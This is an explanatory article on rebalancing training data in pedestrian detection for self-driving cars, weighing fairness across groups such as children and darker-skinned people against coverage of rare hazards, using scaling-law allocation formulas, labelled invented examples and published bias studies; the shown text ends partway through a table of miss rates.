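# Fairness Rebalancing and Rare-Hazard Coverage in Training Data

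## What it means to rebalance a training set

What a machine-learning system learns depends partly on its training mix, which is the share of training examples that comes from each kind. Rebalancing means moving those shares, or the weight each kind carries in training, away from how often that kind occurs naturally. Developers do this mainly to make a system work as well for one group of people as for another, and to help it cope with dangerous situations that seldom occur.

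Suppose a team building a self-driving car can afford to label only 10,000 new driving clips. The car's pedestrian detector misses children more often than adults, so one engineer asks for clips of children on ordinary streets, walking to school or waiting at a crossing. A colleague asks for clips of near-collisions, because the existing data contains very few and a mistake there can kill someone. Each clip chosen for one request leaves one fewer for the other, unless it shows both.

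### Classes, groups and hazards

"Balancing the data" can mean any of three operations, and a team that has done one may believe it has done another.

Rebalancing a training set can mean equalizing its classes, the categories that the system must tell apart, such as pedestrian, cyclist and car. In the public driving dataset nuScenes, the most common class has 10,000 times as many labels as the rarest, according to *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced it. *Class-balanced Grouping and Sampling for Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes an entry that won a detection contest on this dataset, partly by copying scenes that contained rare classes. The copying increased the training set from 28,130 scenes to 128,100 and labeled bicycles from 9,478 to 58,276. But it copied everything else in those scenes too, and 98% of the original scenes had a car in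 them, so labeled cars rose from 413,318 to 1,962,556. The number of cars per bicycle fell only from 44 to 34.

Equalizing demographic groups is different from equalizing classes. A demographic group is a set of people who share an attribute such as age, gender or skin tone, and in a driving dataset these groups usually all fall within the single class "pedestrian". Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, labeled more than 90,000 people in six datasets and found that on average only about 1% were children under 14. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, found 591 children among 20,115 people. Equalizing classes does not by itself raise the share of children among pedestrians. If a team included every pedestrian from *Bias Behind the Wheel* five times, it would have 2,955 children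 among 100,575 people, which is still 2.9%.

Rebalancing can also target rare hazards, which are situations that seldom occur but are likely to cause serious harm if the system handles them wrongly. They belong to the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare in ordinary data. Oversampling means giving them a larger share of training than their natural frequency. The *nuReasoning* dataset (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is an example, with 20,000 clips from ordinary driving logs. A clip qualified only if the event, and not just an odd object in the picture, made the car change what it did, such as by braking, yielding, stopping or changing lanes.

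Hazards, unlike classes and groups, have no equal share to aim for. A developer can give each of ten classes a tenth of the data, but no one can list every hazard. Dividing driving into dangerous and safe doesn't justify making near-collisions half the data either. The team has to choose the share of hazardous examples by judgment or by testing different shares.

### Four tools and what they cost

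The team can rebalance its training set by collecting new examples, repeating or discarding existing ones, or keeping the data unchanged and giving some errors more weight during training.

Collecting is the only one of these that adds information about the world. It is also the expensive one, and for hazards the price keeps rising. *Dash2Sim* (2026) points out that each extra hour of fleet driving yields mostly common scenes. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), Xu, Lin and colleagues automatically searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from the robotaxi company Waymo and found 6,888 miles that matched their criteria for rare and difficult scenes. Human reviewers then kept 30% of that, or about 0.03% of the driving. Children are much easier to find than near-collisions, but someone has to look at each person and record an age. Fernández Llorca and colleagues call this work costly and slow, and it is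 not always reliable. Their annotators disagreed about age in 3% to 8% of cases, depending on the dataset, and about gender in 14% to 42%, counting "unknown" as a possible answer.

Repeating rare examples is easy but adds no new information, and it makes the rare kind look "spikier" than it really is, as *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) puts it. Repetition can still help, because a network rarely learns everything from an example the first time. In language models, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that text seen a second time was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text. The average value of the repeats fell to half after roughly four to ten passes, depending on how much training each model got for its size. Results were worse when the repeats were concentrated on fewer samples, as they are when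 a rare kind is oversampled. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that each further pass did more damage than the one before, and that the damage was greater with larger models and smaller stocks of unique text. We can only guess whether image detectors follow the same curve, but a team with forty examples of near-collisions probably can't match the value of four thousand by repeating them.

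Discarding means removing common examples until they are no more numerous than rare ones. This loses information, but it can work. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried it on 162,770 photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from other hair. Only 1,387 showed blond men, so equalizing all four combinations of hair and gender left 5,548 photographs, about 3% of the set. Accuracy on the worst combination still rose from 79.7% to 85.6%, presumably because gender was no longer a misleading clue to hair color. The networks had already trained on a large general image collection, so they weren't learning from those 5,548 photographs alone. The result depends heavily on what is equalized. Across four datasets, discarding until only the classes were equal gave an average worst-group accuracy of 69.6%,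 below the 73.5% achieved without balancing.

The last tool is loss weighting, which multiplies chosen examples' contribution to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, describe a common rule that makes the weight inversely proportional to how common the class is. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples in each of two classes and 10 in each of two others, so the rule made an error on a rare digit count ten times as much as one on a common digit. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but didn't separate the two rare ones until step 183. With weights, it had learned all the distinctions more evenly by about step 70.

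The advantage of loss weighting tends to vanish as training continues. A network large enough to fit every example eventually reduces nearly all its errors on them to zero, and multiplying a zero error by ten has no effect. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) notes that loss weighting avoids the waste of copying, which processes the same observation repeatedly, and of discarding, which loses observations. But weighting also relies heavily on the few rare examples available. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) shows that large weights can make the estimate of error unstable, and in its experiments weighting helped less than starting with a well-composed dataset.

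Researchers disagree about whether discarding or weighting is better. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that as networks grow, discarding lowers the error of the worst group while weighting raises it. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), which studies retraining only a network's last layer, finds that discarding gives much higher error for both classes. The results may differ because discarding helps when it removes a misleading clue, as with the blond men, and otherwise just loses data. That is a conjecture, so a team would do well to try both methods.

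### What counts as finding a pedestrian

A detector draws a box around each person and attaches a confidence score. To grade it, evaluators compare its box with one that a human drew. The usual measure is intersection over union: the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover between them. Li and colleagues follow the standard rule that an overlap above 50% is a detection and anything less is a miss. The miss rate is then

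miss rate = 1 − (people found) / (people found + people missed).

The threshold is harder to meet when the true box is small. If an adult's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the right size but 10 pixels too far to the left, the overlap is 3,000 divided by 5,000, or 60%, and the adult counts as found. For a child whose box is 20 pixels wide and 50 high, the same error gives an overlap of 500 divided by 1,500, or 33%. The child counts as missed, even though a box that close would be enough to brake for. Children's boxes tend to be smaller, so part of a measured gap between adults and children may come from the threshold.

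A false alarm is the opposite mistake, a box where there is no person. Lowering the confidence required to accept a box reduces misses but increases false alarms, and a car that brakes when nobody is there is also dangerous. The miss rate is more useful for comparing groups. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) treats it as an intuitive indicator of safety risk, because a vehicle may hit a pedestrian it fails to detect. False alarms are hard to assign to a group because they involve no person with an age or gender.

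Many papers report average precision instead. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real people it finds, which is 1 minus the miss rate. As *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) explains, evaluators vary the confidence threshold, trace how precision changes with recall, and condense the curve into one number. On COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, they also average over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. On nuScenes, they use the distance between the centers of the boxes instead of overlap, according to *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021), so scores from the two datasets aren't comparable.

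Average precision is good for ranking algorithms against one another. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that it is much less informative about how well a system performs at one particular setting, which is how a car on the road runs. It can also completely hide performance on particular groups. When Zhu and colleagues added their resampling step, mean average precision over ten classes rose from 37.7 to 42.6, a solid gain, but that figure does not show whether the detector got any better at finding children.

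### Equal data, equal errors and the best worst case

The engineer who wants more children in the data might have any of three goals. The first is equal representation, where each group supplies the same share of the examples. The second is equal error rates. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard version, equal opportunity, which requires that among cases where the right answer is "yes", the system answers "yes" equally often for every group. For pedestrians, that means equal miss rates. A stricter standard, equality of odds, also requires equal false-alarm rates. The third goal is the best worst-group performance, which means making the result as good as possible for whichever group the system serves least well.

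Equal representation describes the training data, while the other two describe the results of training. An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A team has 10,000 labeled people to divide between adults and children, and it trains four detectors.

| Adults / children in training | Adult miss rate | Child miss rate | Gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 / 1,000 | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 40% |
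| 5,000 / 5,000 | 12% | 26% | 14 points | 26% |
| 3,000 / 7,000 | 16% | 22% | 6 points | 22% |
| 1,500 / 8,500 | 24% | 24% | none | 24% |

In this example, children are harder to detect than adults from the same number of pictures, so equal representation leaves them more than twice as likely to be missed. The miss rate for the worse-off group is lowest with 7,000 pictures of children, though a gap remains. Closing the gap entirely takes 8,500, and the detector then misses more children and more adults than it did at 7,000. The miss rate for children rises again because pictures of adults also help the detector learn what a person looks like, and by then it has too few of them.

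### When the two requests compete

Nothing so far puts fairness and hazard coverage in conflict. The two engineers' aims conflict only if three conditions all hold. There seems to be no experiment that varies both changes at once, so these conditions are based on reasoning, not measurement.

The two requests conflict only if they draw on the same fixed budget. If the company can pay for 20,000 clips, both engineers get what they want. That budget can be training weight as well as money. Weights are relative, so making near-collisions count ten times as much makes everything else count for less, even though nobody has labeled or deleted a clip.

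Two kinds of examples compete for share only if they also train the same component. Xu and colleagues contrast modular driving systems, which split the work into perception, prediction and planning, with end-to-end systems, which map raw sensor data directly to driving actions. In a modular system, the examples of children might train the detector and the near-collisions the planner. Both sets may still draw on the same labeling budget, but adding children to the detector's training set doesn't reduce the share of near-collisions in the planner's. In an end-to-end system, a single network learns from all the examples, so increasing the share of one kind reduces the share left for the others.

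Finally, few examples can serve both aims. To do so, an example must fall in the right cell, meaning a combination of a group and a situation, such as children in the road at night. Suppose a team wants 6,000 clips with children and 6,000 near-collisions, but can include only 10,000 clips in total. It can meet both targets if 2,000 of the clips show a near-collision with a child. But children make up around 1% of the labeled people in common datasets, and the hardest scenes make up around 0.03% of driving, so a fleet's logs are unlikely to supply anything close to 2,000 such clips.

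## Dividing a fixed data budget between groups and hazards

When too few clips show both a child and a near-collision, the team has to decide how many examples to give each combination of group and hazard. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the general problem for language models as finding the training mix that minimizes error on whatever the developer cares about, with model size and the amount of training fixed. To solve it, the team needs to know how fast the error for each combination falls as examples are added.

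### How error falls as a group's data grows

Rolf and colleagues propose this approximation for the error on group g:

error_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the total across all groups. Researchers estimate the other parameters by training on many subsets of different sizes.

The own-group term, σ_g² n_g^(−p), shrinks only when the group's own number of examples, n_g, increases. The constant σ_g scales the term, and p sets how quickly it shrinks as examples are added. Doubling the group's examples removes 29% of the term when p = 0.5, but only 7% when p = 0.1.

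The shared term, τ_g² n^(−q), shrinks with every new example from any group. A detector can learn from adults what legs and walking look like, and some of that should help it find children. Rolf and colleagues illustrate this with a simple linear model in which two groups follow the same pattern except for a constant offset. Only a group's own examples help to estimate its offset, so that part of the error falls as 1/n_g. Examples from both groups help to estimate the common pattern, so the rest falls as 1/n. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, τ_g is zero because each model learns only from its own group's data. If group membership has nothing to do with the task, σ_g is zero and the mix of groups doesn't affect the error.

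The last term, δ_g, is a floor that more data can't lower. It would include children whom a parked van hides completely.

Rolf and colleagues fitted this formula to five datasets, letting the exponents differ between groups. Estimates of p ranged from 0.02 to 0.54. For photographs of animals and vehicles, p was about 0.5 and the shared term had almost no influence. For book reviews, the total amount of data mattered more than the amount from each genre. For photographs of skin lesions, images of older patients helped with younger ones, but images of younger patients helped little with older ones. The fitted curves followed the overall trends well, but quite different constants could fit the same data, so the individual estimates are rough.

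### Why a lower average error can require more minority data

Suppose that the team doesn't care about fairness at all and wants only the lowest average error over everyone the car meets. It might seem that 3% of the training data should then show children, if children are 3% of pedestrians. Rolf and colleagues prove that this is usually wrong. In their model, the best share for a group is proportional to

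(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(1+p))

where γ_g is the group's share of the population. With p = 0.5 and the same σ for children and adults, a group that makes up 3% of pedestrians should supply 9% of the training examples.

This is because each additional example from a group reduces error less than the one before. A natural sample of 100,000 people contains 97,000 adults and only 3,000 children, so one more adult improves the detector very little. Although children count for less in the average error, the next example of a child lowers it 5.7 times as much as the next example of an adult.

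This result assumes that the total number of examples is fixed, that each group already has enough data for the curve to apply, and that p and q are the same for every group. If σ is also the same for every group, any group smaller than an equal share should get at least its natural share. If the smaller of two groups is harder to learn, and so has a larger σ, it should get still more. If it is easier to learn, it might need less than its natural share. The exponents often differed between groups in the experiments, so the formula is more reliable for deciding whether to raise or lower a group's share than for setting an exact percentage.

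The experiments also suggest that the team could reduce one group's error considerably with little effect on the average. Across the middle range of mixes, the average error barely moved while the errors of the separate groups changed considerably. With the animal and vehicle photographs, the average rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% of the training set or more than 80%. In other cases, according to *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), a group's share of the data makes no difference to its results.

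For language models, too, the best training mix can differ from the mix a developer cares about. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fitted curves for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on four kinds of text. The predicted best training mix differed from the target mix except when the target was a single kind of text.

### Putting hazards into the same formula

Average error treats every mistake alike, which won't do for hazards. To include them, let w_c be the exposure to cell c, meaning how often the car meets it, multiplied by the severity of a mistake there. If only the own-group term varies with the mix, the team wants to minimize

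harm = Σ w_c σ_c² n_c^(−p), with Σ n_c = N.

At the best mix, moving one example from any cell to another can't reduce harm, so the next example must be worth the same everywhere. The value of the next example in cell c is the slope of its curve:

p w_c σ_c² n_c^(−(p+1)) = λ

where λ is the same number for every cell. Solving for n_c gives

n_c ∝ (w_c σ_c²)^(1/(1+p)).

This is Rolf and colleagues' formula with harm weights in place of population shares. Because the exponent is below 1, a cell's data allocation grows more slowly than its weight. With p = 0.5, a cell with 100 times the weight of another gets about 22 times as much data.

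Examples can also cost more in some cells than in others. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) sets up a similar problem in which each group has a weight and a cost per example. Adding costs to the derivation above means dividing w_c by the price of one example. If a clip of a child in danger costs ten times as much as other clips, the best plan includes about a fifth as many of them, relative to the other cells, as it would at the ordinary price.

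### An example with four cells

Take an invented dataset of 100,000 examples, each showing one pedestrian. Children appear in 3% and hazards in 1%, and the two are independent, so only 30 examples show a child in a hazardous scene. Assume that p = 0.5, that σ² is 1 in every cell, and that a mistake in a hazardous scene does 100 times as much harm as one in an ordinary scene. (That severity figure is also invented, and choosing a real one is a matter of judgment.)

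The table compares five mixes. Each entry gives the number of examples, with the own-group error term, n^(−0.5), in brackets. The last column gives total harm relative to the best mix.

| Mix | Adult, ordinary | Child, ordinary | Adult, hazard | Child, hazard | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 96,030 (0.0032) | 2,970 (0.0183) | 970 (0.0321) | 30 (0.1826) | 4.05 |
| Equal ages | 49,500 (0.0045) | 49,500 (0.0045) | 500 (0.0447) | 500 (0.0447) | 4.95 |
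| Half hazards | 48,500 (0.0045) | 1,500 (0.0258) | 48,500 (0.0045) | 1,500 (0.0258) | 1.04 |
| Both rules | 25,000 (0.0063) | 25,000 (0.0063) | 25,000 (0.0063) | 25,000 (0.0063) | 1.27 |
| Least harm | 45,360 (0.0047) | 4,470 (0.0150) | 45,670 (0.0047) | 4,500 (0.0149) | 1.00 |

In the best mix, the four cells supply about 45.4%, 4.5%, 45.7% and 4.5% of the examples, so children make up 9% of the data and hazards 50%. Neither equalizing the age groups nor raising hazards to half of the data produces this mix.

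Equalizing ages causes more total harm than leaving the data alone. It keeps hazards at 1% of the data but reduces the hazardous scenes with adults from 970 to 500. Adults are in 97% of the dangerous encounters, so the higher error for adults outweighs the improvement for children. An engineer who checked only the overall share of hazards would miss this loss.

Raising the share of hazardous scenes to half of the data brings harm within 4% of the lowest possible level. But it also halves the number of children in ordinary scenes, which raises their error term in those scenes by 41%. In hazardous scenes, the error term for children falls by 86% but is still 5.7 times the adults'.

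Under the mix with the least total harm, the error term for children is about 3.2 times the term for adults, because children are few and add little to the total. That mix is therefore unfair if fairness means equal errors. Applying both simple rules together gives every cell 25,000 examples, which here produces equal errors and the best result for the worst-off group, but raises total harm by 27%. The team can use the formula to quantify this tradeoff, but not to decide whether the fairer result justifies the extra harm.

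Because age and hazard are independent in this example, the best share of children doesn't depend on how severe hazards are. If hazards were only 10 times as severe, they should make up 18% of the data instead of 50%, but children should still make up 9%. The two engineers could therefore each work out one share, and the team could multiply the two to get each cell's share. This doesn't work if children are in danger more often than adults, or if the error curves have different shapes.

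The value of p matters more to the children's share. Children should supply only 4% of the data if p = 0.1, which is close to one estimate for skin lesions, but 15% if p = 1. When error falls slowly as data is added, extra examples of a small group are a poor use of the data budget if the goal is to minimize total harm.

### If only 30 clips of children in danger exist

The best mix needs about 4,500 examples of children in hazardous scenes, but the natural data contains 30. Reaching that total with those 30 alone would mean using each one about 150 times.

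Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this kind of repetition in more than 2,000 language-model training runs. They mixed a small stock of text, such as German, with English text that never ran out. The best number of repeats rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Earlier work, in which all the text repeated, had led to a rule of thumb of about four passes. The fresh English text apparently kept the models from memorizing the small stock too quickly. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached lower error before they did.

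For D distinct examples that a model sees r times each, they estimate the equivalent amount of fresh data as

D × [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))]

where r₁ controls how soon repeats lose their value. However often the examples repeat, they are never worth more than D × (1 + r₁) fresh ones. Suppose that the same formula holds for driving clips and that r₁ is 15, an invented value. The 30 clips could then never be worth more than 480. The error term for that cell would stay above 0.045, about three times what the best mix assumed.

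The least harmful plan under this formula gives the cell about 1,600 places instead of 4,500 and shares the rest among the other cells. Each clip would still be shown about 50 times. The formula for fresh data leaves out the damage from overfitting, which Sedova and colleagues saw when repetition was high, so the best number of places for the cell is probably lower in practice.

In their experiments, when the highest-quality text was very scarce, adding text of slightly lower quality worked better than repeating the best. Training on the top 1% of documents ended with a loss of 2.80, compared with 2.33 for documents from the 90th to the 99th percentile. A driving team might similarly accept clips in which a child steps into the road and the car has plenty of time to stop. Nobody can tell from text experiments how much such clips would help, but they would at least show new children and new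 streets.

### If the hazard clips contain no pedestrians

Many hazards involve no pedestrians, such as a truck losing its load on a highway. If all the hazard clips are like that, the cell for children in danger disappears, leaving three cells. With the same p and severity, the best mix is 47% adults in ordinary scenes, 5% children in ordinary scenes and 48% hazards.

The two requests now conflict directly. In the original example, raising hazards to half of the data left 3,000 children in the training set, because half of them moved into hazardous scenes. Here the same change leaves 1,500, and the system can't learn anything about children from the hazard clips. In a system with a separate detector and planner, the team could avoid most of this loss by using the hazard clips to train only the planner.

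### If examples in one cell help another

The four-cell calculation omits the shared term, but including it doesn't change the best mix because the term depends only on the total number of examples, which is fixed. The best mix does change if examples help some cells more than others.

Cai and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a researcher wants to detect deforestation in satellite images of four countries. An image from one country is worth 30% as much to any other country as a local image. In one country local images are worth half the usual amount, and in another they cost twice as much. With a budget of 1,000, the researcher gets the best average performance by buying 500 images from each of the other two countries and none from these two. The average score is then 21.4, compared with 18.8 for equal numbers of images and 18.4 for numbers in proportion to land area. The two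 countries without images each score 17.3, which is better than under equal sampling for one (16.7) and worse for the other (19.5).

With the same 30% transfer, the mix with the least total harm in the pedestrian example contains no examples of children. It splits the data almost evenly between adults in ordinary scenes and adults in hazardous ones. Children benefit from all 100,000 of those examples at 30% of their value, so their error term is 0.0058, compared with 0.015 in the best mix without transfer. It is still 47% higher than the term for adults. In this example, any transfer above about 5% removes children from the best mix.

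A team would be unwise to act on that result. It follows from the assumption that an adult example helps the model detect children by the same fixed fraction of what a child example would in every scene, and from a measure of harm that gives little weight to a small group. If adult examples help less than the team thinks, all the resulting harm falls on children. A team that uses total harm to divide its data should therefore also set a minimum amount of data for each group, or a limit on each group's error.

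Transfer can also be negative. Rolf and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on 16,965 images from several medical studies. One study supplied 7,401 of them, all showing benign lesions. Removing that study's images from the training data raised the classifier's score on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect. The shared term can't represent this effect because it doesn't allow additional data of any kind to do harm.

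### Changing the weights instead of the data

If a team can't change its data, it can try to get the same effect by changing the loss. Importance weighting multiplies each example's error by its group's target share divided by the group's actual share. To train as if half the pedestrians were children when only 3% are, the team gives each child a weight of about 16.7 and each adult a weight of about 0.52. On average, the weighted error then equals the error on the target mix.

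In the scaling model, weighting changes how much each error counts in training, but it does not change n_g. Rolf and colleagues prove that for almost any combination of weights and data, a different combination would estimate the same target with less random variation. They also found that weighting helped most when one group was nearly absent from the training set, and that it made results worse on the book reviews.

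In deep networks, importance weights can lose almost all their effect over long training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with weights that favored one animal or the other by up to 256 to 1. After enough training, most of these weights had no visible effect. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of the test images, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and reached the same conclusion. L2 regularization, which penalizes large network parameters, restored some of the effect. But the weights' influence then depends on the strength of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton see no principled way to set it.

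Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, aims to minimize the error of whichever group has the highest error, instead of the average error. It adjusts the group weights during training rather than fixing them in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give a practical algorithm that keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. The algorithm then updates the network in proportion to those weights, so a group with high loss has more influence until its loss falls closer to that of the other groups.

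This also fails if the network memorizes its training set, because no group's loss then stands out. On the celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group was 41.1% with ordinary settings, with or without group DRO. With a much stronger L2 penalty, it was 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% without.

Small groups need further help because a network can do well on their few training examples and still do badly on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where the developer tunes the constant C. This term has the same form as the own-group term with p = 0.5. They tried this on 4,795 composite pictures of birds, only 56 of which showed waterbirds on land. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. When C was too large, small groups improved at the expense of large ones.

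Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with the simpler method of drawing equally from every group, after tuning both.

| Task | Ordinary training | Equal draws | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Celebrities' hair color | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether two sentences agree | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

These figures are accuracies for the worst group. Average accuracy fell by one to four points with group DRO, which may be acceptable when the worst group is the concern.

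For hazards, though, prioritizing the worst-performing group is questionable. Group DRO doesn't account for how often a situation occurs or how much harm a mistake does. If darkness makes one cell hard however much data it has, the method will keep giving that cell more weight. Cai and colleagues show the same problem in data collection. They simulated genetic risk scores for an invented disease and always collected the next data from the group for which the scores performed worse. All the new data came from the same group, which gained almost nothing, while the other group missed a large possible improvement.

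### Estimating the curves before buying the data

To use any of these formulas, a team must first estimate σ and p by training on some data. Rolf and colleagues tested this approach with a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres. They fitted the curves, predicted the mix that would give the best result for the worse-off genre, and drew new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews. On average, the predicted mix did better for that genre than equal or natural shares, and it didn't raise the overall error. But the predictions were unstable, especially for sets much larger than the pilot. Over ten trials, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 4% when the new set was the same size as the pilot, and from almost nothing to 82% when it was eight times as large.

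It is safer to buy data in batches and update the estimates after each one. Cai and colleagues propose drawing each batch from the group where it should bring the largest gain. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to driving in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*. They sorted 31,539 clips by city and ran small trials to fit a curve of how quickly each city's clips improved the system. They fit these curves only once, at the start, and then chose clips one at a time from the city with the largest expected gain. The method first chose clips from Boston and Singapore, then moved to Pittsburgh as the expected gains from those two cities declined. With 4,000 clips, the system scored 84.3 on a combined measure of safe and lawful driving, compared with 80.4 when the clips were chosen at random. The method could match random selection with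 about 80% fewer clips.

A team could define its clusters by age and hazard instead of by city, but no one seems to have tried it. The method assumes that clips from one cluster barely affect the value of clips from another, and the transfer example shows how much can depend on that assumption. The measure of success matters too. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that the error between the system's planned path and recorded driving followed a power law, but found no such law in closed-loop tests, where the system's own actions determine what happens next. A curve fitted to recordings may therefore poorly predict how many clips the team needs to prevent collisions.

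## What pedestrian detectors miss and what rebalancing changes

The formulas above assume that a detector does badly on a small group partly because it trained on few examples of that group. Researchers have often measured which pedestrians detectors miss, but they have seldom retrained a detector on a different mix to see whether the gap between groups closes. Without that test, they can't rule out other causes, such as the size of the people in the picture, the light, or how closely evaluators require predicted boxes to match the labeled ones.

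### Skin tone: a gap that comes and goes

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) ran an early test of whether detectors perform differently by skin tone. They used BDD100K, a dataset of American street scenes. It had no skin tone labels, so crowd workers sorted the pedestrians in its training images by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and describes how easily skin burns in the sun. Types 1 to 3 were grouped as lighter-skinned and types 4 to 6 as darker-skinned. In a trial, even a single annotator labeled small figures inconsistently, so the researchers kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. They also dropped unclear cases. This left 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people in the training images, and 387 and 100 in the validation images used to evaluate the detectors.

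The researchers tested eight detectors trained on COCO but never on BDD100K. At the usual overlap threshold of 50%, average precision was 92.0% for the lighter-skinned group and 91.4% for the darker-skinned group. At a threshold of 75%, it was 67.1% and 55.9%. So the detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. The gap at the 75% threshold was still 12.5 points after the researchers excluded partly hidden people. A detector they trained on BDD100K had a smaller gap in the same direction in daylight. At night the gap reversed, but the night images showed only 15 darker-skinned people.

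Wilson and colleagues warn that their validation set is too small to establish whether detectors perform differently on lighter- and darker-skinned people. By their rule, a score from n people can be off by √(ln(1/0.05)/n) at 95% confidence. That is 17 points for 100 people and between 8 and 9 for 387. Confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people, more than they knew of in any academic driving dataset. They find some reassurance in seeing the gap in many detectors, but those detectors were all tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people.

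The appendix gives another reason for caution. On the larger BDD100K training set, which was also new to the COCO-trained detectors, the strict gap disappeared, with scores of 62.0% for the lighter-skinned group and 62.2% for the darker-skinned group. At the 50% threshold, the detectors did better on the darker-skinned group, by 93.2% to 90.7%. Leaving out partly hidden people brought back a strict gap of 3.5 points.

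Li and colleagues later tested eight detectors on what appear to be the same 3,513 people, since the counts for each group are identical. The average miss rate was 30.15% for lighter-skinned people and 29.71% for darker-skinned people. This doesn't necessarily contradict the large gap found in 2019, which came from the 487 people in the validation images, not from these 3,513. They also counted misses at 50% overlap, where Wilson and colleagues had found hardly any gap. Half of the detectors Li and colleagues tested specialized in pedestrians, while the 2019 detectors were all general-purpose. In both studies, general-purpose detectors did slightly better with darker skin on these 3,513 people at 50% overlap.

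King's College London's announcement of an earlier version of this research, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, reported that accuracy was just over 7.5% higher for light-skinned pedestrians and described the shortage of dark-skinned people in training data as a major cause. The final paper reports no such gap. Its experiments didn't change any training data, so they couldn't have shown that the shortage was the cause.

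### What tripling the weight did

Wilson and colleagues retrained a detector, which makes their study unusual. They kept the BDD100K images the same and changed only the loss, giving more weight to errors on darker-skinned people. They trained the detector ten times at each setting. The table gives average precision at the strict 75% threshold.

| Weight on darker-skinned people | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned | Gap |
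|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 59.8% | 53.5% | 6.3 points |
| 2 | 60.8% | 55.7% | 5.1 points |
| 3 | 63.4% | 58.3% | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 63.0% | 57.3% | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 62.1% | 56.3% | 5.8 points |

Tripling the weight of the 789 darker-skinned pedestrians makes them count like 2,367, not far below the 2,724 lighter-skinned pedestrians. Detection of darker-skinned pedestrians improved by 4.8 points, which brought it close to the original level for lighter-skinned pedestrians. But detection of lighter-skinned pedestrians also improved by 3.6 points, so the gap shrank by only 1.2 points. Larger weights helped both groups less.

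Wilson and colleagues conclude that careful weighting may help one group without hurting the other. They also argue that "too little data" can mean both that a small group gives the detector less to learn from and that it counts for less in the loss. Weighting corrects only the group's smaller share of the loss, so any gain from it suggests that this share was part of the problem.

Both scores could also have risen simply because the extra weight went to large, clearly visible people, at the expense of everything else in the pictures, and the test counted only large people. A run that tripled the weight on 789 randomly chosen pedestrians would have separated the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report one. The training runs were also short, at 3,350 steps of eight images each, and loss weights tend to have their strongest effect early in training. The results come from the same 100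 darker-skinned people as before, so the ten repetitions show how much the scores vary with chance in training, but not with the choice of test images.

### Children, and women at night

Miss rates differ much more by age than by skin tone. Li and colleagues labeled pedestrians in four datasets, keeping those who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly in view. On average, the eight detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Overall, the detectors missed 21.52% of women and 20.32% of men, but this difference was not significant.

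These averages mix two very different kinds of detector, and they also mix day with night. The table separates them.

| Miss rate | General-purpose (4 detectors) | Pedestrian-specific (4 detectors) | All 8, day | All 8, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 9.3% | 38.2% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 34.9% | 52.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 7.0% | 33.6% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
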